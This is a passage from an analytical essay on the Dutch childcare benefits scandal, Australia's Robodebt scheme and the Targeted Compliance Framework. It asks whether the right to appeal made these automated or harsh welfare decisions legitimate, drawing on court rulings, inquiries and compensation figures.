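The mother with the €300 shortfall must first file her objection with the tax authority itself. A former official who handled such objections between 2014 and 2016 later wrote to parliament that the department treated parents unfairly and lacked a sound legal basis for its actions. He had told his supervisor this several times, without result.

If a parent's objection fails, she can go to the district court, which decides largely on the documents in a file compiled by the tax authority. The 2020 committee found that the authority had given judges incomplete information, and a parent can hardly ask for a document she doesn't know exists.

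Access to files is still a problem in the redress cases. One woman applied for the payment meant for parents who had wrongly been given the "intent or gross negligence" label. The benefits agency, which has taken over this work from the tax authority, refused because it found no sign of the label in its systems. She replied that she had no way to check this. The Raad van State sided with her on this point in its interim ruling of 25 November, summarised in *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026). The court held that the agency need not hand over the whole debt-collection file, but that "no label" is not a sufficient answer when the file contains no information either way. The agency must explain which systems it searched and how. Before ruling, the judges had asked agency staff to demonstrate their searches at the hearing, which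 most claimants could not arrange themselves.

At the district court, the mother's chances depended on earlier rulings by the Council of State. Some district judges had at first interpreted the law more leniently, but the Council of State overturned their rulings, and most judges then followed its stricter interpretation. If she appealed, her case went to the same court that had set that interpretation. De Appelbloesem's clients went through several lawsuits, which ended with a ruling that the law required them to repay.

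Some parents did win. Early in 2017 the Council of State ruled against the tax authority in a case about the Eindhoven group. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority who now runs the redress operation, read the ruling and wrote a memo calling the authority's conduct reprehensible and recommending compensation for the victims. Her superiors ignored it. The authority plainly failed to meet the condition that a correction should reach everyone in the same position, because it had both the ruling and its own lawyer's account of what followed from it.

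### Why the Council of State held to the strict reading

The wording of Article 26 was the main reason. If parliament had ordered full recovery, the general duty of Dutch agencies to keep burdens proportionate could not help the mother, because judges do not normally set aside a clear statutory command for producing a harsh result. The Dutch constitution also forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. Political signals also favoured full recovery. A minister had told parliament that a milder approach was legally impossible, and after 2013 parliament wanted a stricter one.

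A highest court also has reasons to follow its earlier rulings. District courts and the agency rely on them, and a sudden exception looks unfair to everyone who has already paid. Each case reached the judges separately, as a dispute over one parent's invoices, so they had difficulty seeing that the same rule was ruining families across the country.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law in two rulings, although Parliament had not amended the relevant text. A parent who had paid part of the costs could now be entitled to a proportionate part of the benefit. The tax authority could also weigh the consequences for a parent before recovering money, and recover less than the full sum. For the mother in the example, this would reduce the debt from €10,800 to €270. The court now read Article 26 as setting what a parent owed without obliging the authority to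 collect all of it.

In October 2021 a working group of district judges concluded that they had followed the strict line for too long when they could have looked harder for leeway in individual cases. The Council of State's judges published their own reflection the next month. They accepted that they should have abandoned the strict line earlier and had given parents too little protection, and they apologised.

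This history poses a difficulty for the weak form of the sufficiency claim, which holds that a right to challenge is enough for legitimacy once a valid law authorises the scheme. A valid law authorised the recovery of childcare benefit and independent judges heard the appeals, so the claim implies that the demands for repayment were legitimate until October 2019.

Someone who thinks appeal rights are enough can reply that these appeals were not effective, because the judges had misread the law. That seems right in hindsight, but a parent in 2015 could not have relied on it, because in practice the law was whatever the highest court said it was. And if an appeal is effective only when the judges reach the right answer, being able to appeal does not show that a decision is legitimate. Someone outside the appeal system has to be able to find out when its answers are wrong.

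### Who exposed the affair

In this case the outsiders were a lawyer, an ombudsman, two members of parliament and two newsrooms. Eva González Pérez represented parents from the Eindhoven agency, which her husband ran. She lost many arguments in court, but the cases uncovered documents and showed that the parents' problems were connected. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report on 232 of these parents. He strongly criticised the tax authority's harshness and recommended compensation. He couldn't order the authority to pay, and it did not follow the recommendation at the time.

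Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament for a governing party, and Renske Leijten, a member for an opposition party, kept questioning the ministry. *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the story to the public in September 2018. Leijten's Socialist Party opened a hotline and in August 2019 gave the responsible state secretary a book of grievances based on 280 complaints. Palmen's memo became public only in October 2020, shortly before the parliamentary hearings.

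Individual challenges helped, since without the Eindhoven lawsuits others would have had much less to work with. But the cases became a scandal only because people who could compare many of them and embarrass a minister took them up. The Council of State changed its reading of the law thirteen months after the first big news stories. Publicity may have influenced the timing, though that is hard to prove.

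### What the inquiries found

A committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, carried out the first official review. In March 2020 it recommended extending compensation from about 300 parents to others whom the tax authority had treated with institutional bias. Critics thought the review was too gentle on the Council of State, where Donner had been vice-president.

A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament for the harsh law, the government and the tax authority for how they applied it, and the administrative courts for helping to keep that practice going for years. In the committee's view, the law did not make this practice inevitable, so the judges had a choice.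 The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

A full parliamentary inquiry then looked more widely at fraud policy in several kinds of benefit. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that legislators, government and courts had all failed to protect people's basic rights, and warned that this could happen again. The Dutch debate has since turned partly to the courts' powers, and the coalition that took office in 2024 agreed to pursue a constitutional court.

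These inquiries agree that the strict law did great harm and that no branch of the state stopped it in time. They are less useful on the risk model, because questioning witnesses about policy is a poor way to find out how many families the software selected.

### Redress in late 2026

The October 2019 ruling did little for parents whose cases had already ended, because those decisions were final. The state therefore had to create a separate redress operation, which now has its own law. Parents could apply until the end of 2023.

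About 69,600 did, and by the end of 2025 the operation had recognised 63% of them as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000. The formula starts with the amount by which the state wronged the parent, then adds 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. If the mother's problems lasted eight years and the state wronged her by the full €10,800, the two additions come to €10,700. Her total would be €21,500, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum. The average award is about €40,400, and 1,864 parents got more than €90,000.

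The redress operation has also tested how well agencies review their own past conduct. Staff first did a quick check, then a fuller assessment with more time, more data and a conversation with the parent. Palmen reports that the fuller assessment identified about 14,740 parents as victims whom the first check had missed. The government gave a slightly higher figure, 14,805, in an answer to the Dutch senate in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About a third of all recognised victims would have gone without compensation if the first check had been final.

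Parents had also filed 19,903 objections to redress decisions by the end of 2025, and 8,703 of these were still open. Nearly half of the closed objections ended without a formal decision, often because the parent and the agency settled. When the agency did make a decision, it agreed with the parent fully in 21% of cases and partly in another 16%. These rates are weak evidence about the parents who did not object, but they do suggest that the right to object to redress decisions is worth having.

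The largest backlog concerns parents who say their actual losses, such as lost work or damaged health, exceed the standard award. About 16,000 of them were waiting for a decision, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), which summarises two rulings of 2 December. In mid-August the agency was working on only 2,770 of these applications, and it could not tell the judges how long an application usually takes.

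Four in five parents choose to have their losses assessed by a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up rather than through the ministry's online desk, although the desk can make an offer within a month and the foundation takes three times as long. The foundation completes about 300 applications a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). If four fifths of the 16,000 waiting parents went to the foundation, it would need more than three and a half years at its present pace.

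The government now expects to miss the target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October. The total budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is roughly €274,000 for each recognised parent, though the money also covers debts, payments to children and operating costs.

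A parent can go to court when the agency takes too long to decide, and the court will agree that it is late. In the rulings of 2 December, the Council of State kept the standard order that the agency must decide within two weeks. The judges know this is unrealistic, but they consider themselves bound by the deadline in the law because they lack the information to set another. They also kept the penalty for missing it at zero until 3 June 2027 because they think a fine would not speed up the agency. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with effective legal protection for parents. The Council of State overruled a lower court, Midden-Nederland, that had tried other deadlines and penalties.

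The children of one affected mother had to bring an ordinary civil claim, because the tax authority had addressed its decisions to her and they had no decision of their own to appeal. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for the damage they had suffered, as Blik op nieuws reported in *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. According to Van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*, the judges reasoned in the interim judgment that the state could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm the children. On 3 December three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the state secretary about the judgment in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

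## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated programme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. In the Dutch affair, the highest court upheld the tax authority for years, whereas Australians who took a Robodebt claim to a tribunal usually won. The government nevertheless went on claiming money from other people in the same way. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, that is roughly A$4,070 claimed and A$1,970 collected per person.

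### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits for jobseekers and students depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and the payment falls as earnings rise. The tax office instead has the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Income averaging divides that total by the number of fortnights in the period, which is 26 for a full year.

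Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 income across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that each payment should have been A$425 lower, which is half of the A$850 above that threshold. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

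The department also assumed that an overpayment was the recipient's fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her debt to A$6,077.50. Nothing justified this fee, according to a speech by the judge who then led the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts a job in January spends half the tax year on benefit and half on a salary.

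People on unemployment and youth payments made up 75% of those affected, and only 20% to 40% of recipients of these payments earned anything while on benefit, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Any wages the others earned that year came from before or after their time on benefit.

Averaging can also make a payment look too low. Someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$300 every second fortnight loses A$75 of her benefit in each of those 13 fortnights. She averages A$150 a fortnight, which would not reduce her benefit, so by the department's own method it owed her A$975, but the scheme looked only for overpayments.

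### What the recipient had to prove

Before Robodebt, the department already compared its records with the tax office's. A compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, officers stopped doing this. The department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it, usually online and without contact with staff.

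If she didn't reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that she owed the money. It then deducted money from her benefit, sent debt collectors, or took money from her tax refund or bank account. In 2016, Parliament abolished the six-year limit on recovering such debts, so a letter could concern a job she had left long ago, with an employer that no longer existed.

People who sent in payslips could have their entitlement calculated from their real earnings. Debts based on averaged income therefore fell mainly on those who hadn't opened the letter, had lost the evidence or couldn't use the website. Staff could flag vulnerable people for exemption or extra help, but these flags often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

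Ministers also made it frightening to dispute a debt. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, said on national television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and added that people might end up in prison.

### The tribunal rulings

A recipient who disputed a debt first had to ask for an internal review by another official. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, several inquiries heard that the agency had refused some people this review or diverted them to a less formal reassessment. The agency still publishes no figures on how many people ask for internal review or how many succeed.

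The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Benefit cases had two tiers. First-tier hearings were private and informal, normally with only the recipient present, which suited people without lawyers. But the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so nobody outside a case learned how it had ended. In the second tier, both sides had to appear, and the tribunal usually published its decision.

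Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided such a case in March 2017. Before the hearing, he ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to attend. The department did not attend, and in its written reply it left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He later called it "a simple issue" in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

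The department decided it had no grounds to appeal. It complied in that case, but did not tell the tribunal or other recipients about the ruling, and kept averaging. Elizabeth Bundy, the official who ran its internal reviews, later admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year, the last in September. That same month, the cabinet rejected his reappointment, which he said "came as a surprise" in testimony reported by ABC News (2023).

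Other members reached similar conclusions. By Kyrou's count, the first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, so the department lost on this point about four times in five. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten told parliament that the government had lost 424 times, and that in more than 500 tribunal cases its lawyers had never argued that any law allowed the practice. Shorten was the responsible minister in the next government and was attacking his predecessors, but his count is close to Kyrou's.

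The department lost little when a tribunal ruled against it. There was roughly one tribunal decision on averaging for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. If each of the 431 debts was of average size, those rulings put about A$1.8 million in doubt, or a thousandth of what the government was claiming. Appealing was far riskier, because a published decision or a court judgment could undermine all the other debts. In May 2018, an official recommended against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

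The department argued that because tribunal members disagreed, it was free to prefer those who accepted averaging. This argument has some merit, since no first-tier decision bound other members. But an agency that sincerely believes the law is unsettled has a reason to appeal and have the question resolved. The department's lawyers had read the adverse decisions and found no legal error in them.

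### Amato and the first class action

The department avoided a ruling in the Federal Court too. Emails in InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) show that when one woman brought a test case there, the department recalculated her debt from her actual income instead of defending its use of averaging. Craig Storen, a former general manager, later testified that the department still regarded averaging as valid then. The head of the inquiry asked him why, in that case, it had not defended the method in court. By March 2019 the department had legal advice that averaging was unlawful, but the scheme continued for another eight months.

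Deanna Amato, a client of the public legal service Victoria Legal Aid, brought the next case. The department had taken her tax refund to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. She claimed interest on the money, so recalculating the debt would not settle her claim. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. On 27 November it conceded her case, and the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the department had not validly claimed the debt because an average was not enough to show that she owed anything.

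The Federal Court never heard a contested argument about averaging, because the government conceded first. But the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) credits the court with ending the scheme in mid-2020.

Eight days before the Amato order, Katherine Prygodicz and others had started a class action. The department had twice pursued Prygodicz for a debt of more than A$14,000. The claimants argued that the government had enriched itself unjustly and had been negligent. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million for people who had paid averaged debts, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Split equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, the settlement would come to about A$294 each.

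### Why the other checks failed

A new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation, and calls the failure of institutional checks "equally disheartening".

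In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, in writing that the plan would need new legislation. He signed the document and asked the departments to develop the proposal. By 3 March a version for the cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

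The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed within weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it. According to AAP News' *Grossly disappointing*, the investigation found that Morrison had not been corrupt and blamed the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. Both findings can be true, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

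Legal advice cannot restrain an agency if officials can leave it out of the papers decision-makers read. Holmes recommended that the cabinet see any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation. She also wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and produced a report that helped the government defend itself. His Dutch counterpart, by contrast, sharply criticised the tax authority but was ignored. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the Australian report had been obtained through deception involving the Department of Social Services. Its recommendations include a legal duty on departments and their staff to assist the Ombudsman and a stronger power for him to obtain information, which would make him less dependent on the good faith of the people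 he investigates.

Holmes concluded that the department could continue the scheme because it told neither the tribunal nor other applicants about the unpublished rulings. Officials had not told the head of the department either, although the law required that person to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The Administrative Review Council, whose job was to monitor the whole appeals system, could have noticed the pattern, but the government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, the same one that launched Robodebt.

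Most of these failures had little to do with software. The averaging formula was simple enough for tribunal members to understand and reject, and lawyers had objected to it before anyone automated it. But automation removed the compliance officer who used to check each file, which let the department send out hundreds of thousands of doubtful claims. The Commission therefore spent much of its report on ministers, lawyers and senior officials, as well as proposing rules for automated decisions.

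### Compensation since the Commission

The inquiry published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen in 2021. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, meaning that the officials knew or did not care that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm.

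Misfeasance is hard to prove, and no court had to decide the claim because the parties settled in September 2025. Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He thought the misfeasance case was even stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when the scheme's problems had become well known.

The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million from 2021. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal costs and administration. People who repaid money they did not owe can receive a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who had an averaged debt but paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show some loss.

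Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed materially to someone's death. People whose debts were calculated from income details they supplied after receiving a letter get nothing, because those debts were not based on averaging.

About 125,000 people are due to share the money, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. They would receive roughly A$3,500 each on average if the fund is fully used, after A$35 million for the company that financed the appeal and some smaller sums. The company is challenging its share, Caulfield (2026) reported in August in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

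Even if all 125,000 claimants were among the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, take-up would be only 29%. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their entitlement, though the court later accepted some late registrations. One class member objected that nobody had needed to register for the 2021 payments, and that poor and marginalised people were the least likely to realise that they now had to. The judge still approved the settlement. Most victims did not register even though the state's liability was settled and money was available, which suggests that few would have started a legal dispute on their own.

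Parliament passed a law to protect the payments on 17 September 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. The law excludes them from the income tests for benefits and veterans' pensions and from rules that let the government recover compensation, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, Centrelink might have treated a payment as income. Under the rule in the earlier example, a recipient of the A$1,750 would then lose A$800 of benefit in the fortnight it arrived. A separate law is to exempt the payments from income tax by mid-2027, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

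The law firm running the settlement expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a false debt in early 2017 and chose the fixed payment will have waited almost ten years for A$1,750.

### Whether the right to challenge worked

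One can reasonably argue that legal challenges worked. Tribunal members saw the scheme's flaw and mostly ruled against the department, as independent reviewers should. One claimant with a publicly funded lawyer then forced the government to concede, and class actions won money for people who had never complained. If nobody had been able to sue, the scheme might have lasted much longer, since ministers were still defending it and expected large savings from it.

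However, averaging continued for thirty-two months after Carney's first ruling. The department started 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so four fifths of them began after, in the Commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent. If debts were spread in the same proportion, about 350,000 of the 433,000 people would have avoided a debt had the department stopped at the start of 2017.

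Carney suggested that prompt action on his rulings might have limited the victims to "only a few hundred". That estimate looks far too low given the number of reviews already under way. Some of the harm was irreversible. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Much of the redress also came from outside the appeals system. The second settlement provides more than four times as much compensation as the first, reached in 2021, and it relies on documents that became public only because of a Royal Commission. A newly elected government chose to hold that inquiry into a scheme its opponents had run. If the previous government had stayed in power, the first settlement might well have been the only one.

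Defenders of appeal rights can answer that Australia designed its system badly and has since fixed it. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that its president considers to involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend. The president must report systemic problems to ministers, and can send important cases to a senior panel whose rulings other members normally have to consider. Parliament has also revived the Administrative Review Council. Kyrou believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers.

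His confidence seems mostly justified, although he concedes that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the senior panel by settling the case on terms that suit the applicant. The president could then refer the problem to ministers and the Council. These reforms give somebody other than the claimant the job of looking for a pattern. Recent figures show why that is needed. In 2023–24 the old tribunal changed 49% of the first-tier social security decisions brought to it, up from 26% a year earlier. Some of those cases concerned income apportionment, a different method of spreading wages over time that also proved unlawful. The agency had used it until December 2020. Claimants could not have noticed the rise from their own cases because it showed only in the totals.

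Robodebt is less of a problem for the weak form of the sufficiency claim than the Dutch case is, because the weak form requires a valid law. No law authorised averaged debts, so on this view they were never legitimate. But the weak form also relies on challenges to keep an agency within the law. For more than two years, the department could lose most of its cases on averaging and still decide which of them reached a court.

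## Australia since Robodebt: job-seeker penalties and aged care funding

The Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Two months later, outside lawyers advising Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on a separate issue noticed that another welfare system might be unlawful. Its software was cancelling unemployed people's benefits automatically, although an official was now supposed to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. DEWR let the cancellations continue for almost ten more months.

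A newer system has set older people's home-care funding since November 2025. Its critics mostly accept that the software follows the law, but they object that the law doesn't let the assessor who meets the older person change the result.

### How a job seeker could lose her benefit

Australians on unemployment benefits normally have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who repeatedly fail to do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the framework works.

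Private employment services providers, under contract to the government, supervise most job seekers. If a job seeker misses an appointment and the provider sees no valid reason, it gives them a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check that their plan is realistic. After five, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment. If it finds them capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone".

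She loses a week's benefit for her next failure there and two weeks' benefit for the one after that. A third failure cancels the benefit, and she has to reapply and go four weeks without payment. Someone with a partner received A$715.10 a fortnight in mid-2025, so the three penalties came to about A$358, A$715 and A$1,430. Job seekers are unlikely to have savings to cover this, since researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight.

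### The discretion that the software left out

Until April 2022, the law said that the department "must" reduce or cancel the benefit of someone in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia decided whether the person's excuse was reasonable. If it was not, the official recorded the failure and the software cancelled the benefit at once. The automatic cancellation was lawful because the official had nothing else to decide.

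On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". The official now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for this person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. She may have no good excuse for missing the appointment, but losing four weeks' income would be a harsh penalty for being late.

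Neither agency changed the software or the instructions to staff. Officials kept recording failures and the system kept cancelling benefits immediately, so nobody considered the second question. This continued for almost 27 months, until 4 July 2024, and led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

In every one of these decisions, an official had looked at the file, usually spoken to the job seeker, and rejected her excuse. That would have satisfied a rule that merely required "human involvement", but the software still set the outcome because it didn't let the official choose a milder one.

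The missing step seems to have changed the outcome in most cases. DEWR later decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the system, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those who unlawfully lost their benefit, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

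### Why the agencies' own checks missed it

DEWR had drafted the amendment, but its staff believed the new wording would only bring the law into line with existing practice. The policy team assumed the legal team knew how the software worked, while the legal team assumed the policy team understood what the amendment meant. DEWR went on automating decisions after the amendment. Its lawyers later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the new provision was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

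Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the law changed. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting on the draft was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not meant to change any process and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia had raised the matter again.

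After the amendment took effect, the agencies' quality checks could not find the error because they compared the system with the wrong standard. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. It did, but the rules were out of date. Services Australia had a procedure for spotting decisions that the law did not support, and a team that investigated cases of serious harm to customers. Both were based on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful, so an automatic cancellation did not prompt further investigation.

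Random file checks, recommended in the earlier discussion of Jerry Mashaw's work instead of relying on appeals, would have had the same weakness. Checkers who asked only whether the official had dealt correctly with the job seeker's excuse could have passed every file. Somebody had to compare the code with the statute, and in September 2023 the outside lawyers did so more or less by accident.

DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the point. It received a draft in March 2024, paused these cancellations in July and got the final version in September. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought it had enough information to act once it had the draft. In his view, DEWR had made job seekers bear the risk of its own uncertainty. It could have paused the penalties while it waited, at little cost to the government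 because the numbers were small, whereas an unlawful cancellation left a person without income for a month.

The missing discretion was one of several faults. DEWR had known since April 2020 that an IT error was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long. It found a second, similar error in 2021, and the two affected 1,165 job seekers. The repairs introduced a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in 2025 and could not give an assurance that its decisions were sound.

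### What a job seeker could challenge

Job seekers could ask for a review of a cancellation and then go to the tribunal. But the standard letter said that the person had no reasonable excuse for failing to meet a requirement, without explaining why the official had rejected the excuse, and mentioned the right of review in small print at the end. The letter also stated that it was a notice of a decision under social security law, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that many recipients would realise this meant they could go to the tribunal. In one of the four recorded investigations his staff examined, the official did not offer a review by phone either.

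A woman who did understand the letter would probably have argued that her excuse was a good one, because the letter gave her no other reason. To find the real error, she would have had to know that the law had changed, that the official should have considered a second question, and that the software had acted before anyone could consider it. Even a tribunal might have missed the error, because it would decide the case afresh, using the discretion itself, and could restore her payment without asking whether the first official had used it.

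There were also few cases, about 36 a month across the country. If one in twenty of these job seekers had reached the tribunal, it would have heard fewer than two cases a month. Even the hundreds of rulings on Robodebt did not stop that scheme.

Many of the earlier steps carried no right of review. A job seeker normally collected five demerits before Services Australia assessed her, and she could not appeal against them. She also could not appeal against the assessment that moved her into the Penalty Zone, because the law treats it as an administrative process rather than a decision. DEWR said that job plans told people they could appeal provider decisions affecting their payments, but other information from the agencies suggested that many of these decisions could not be appealed.

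Payments in the Penalty Zone also stopped automatically when a provider reported a failure, before the job seeker had given her side. The Ombudsman recommended that job seekers ideally have five days to get in touch or give a reason before payment stopped. A person with no money for food or phone credit would find it hard to prepare a case.

A second look at job seekers' excuses did correct many mistakes. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seekers. Common reasons were that they had been ill or had confused the date, time or place. From July to September 2024, it found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In about three fifths of those cases, the main reason was information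 that the person had not disclosed before.

The agency started these reviews itself, so they reached people who would never have appealed. The reviews also depended heavily on how well someone could describe their troubles to a stranger over the phone. Officials were good at checking individual cases and corrected thousands of mistakes, but they missed the error that made the final step unlawful for everyone, which they had not been asked to look for.

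### Compensation and the return of penalties

DEWR reviewed all 964 cases without waiting for complaints, which is better than the Australian government did for most of Robodebt. By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit at the lower rate. Anyone who had also paid late fees, borrowed money or suffered distress had to make a separate claim.

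The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair. The first letter to affected people did not say when the cancellation had happened, and the final letter did not say how much money they would get. People whom DEWR did not intend to compensate could send more information, but this might mean finding records from three years earlier. Of these 313 people, 54 (about 17%) had done so. Some of the others may have agreed with DEWR's conclusion, but it is hard to believe that most did.

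In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it. The government also announced A$44 million for the system, largely to pay for human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a benefit, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Services Australia already had officials on these cases in 2022, so more staff will help only if the software cannot reduce or cancel a benefit before they decide.

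On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two parts of the framework. It can again suspend someone's benefit for refusing suitable work, and cancel a suspended benefit if the recipient doesn't reconnect with the employment service within four weeks. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful in 2025 are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan (2026), said he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with a human involved where the law requires discretion.

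Reconnection cancellations affect far more people than the penalties in the first report. There were more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause, according to a joint statement by welfare groups, Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). A separate software fault shortened the four-week period by two days. The period should have started when the agency told a person that she had to reconnect, but the system counted from the notice of her original failure. The Ombudsman's second report cites an analysis in *The Guardian* that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000.

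DEWR says it has tested the changes and improved its guidance. The welfare groups, which sit on the department's advisory group for the framework, replied that the department had not shown how the new process would prevent unlawful decisions. They also said callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three hours to get help with unfair penalties. A wait that long could defeat a right of review as surely as a missing paragraph in a letter. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that the Antipoverty Centre had published a guide to people's rights to help them protect themselves.

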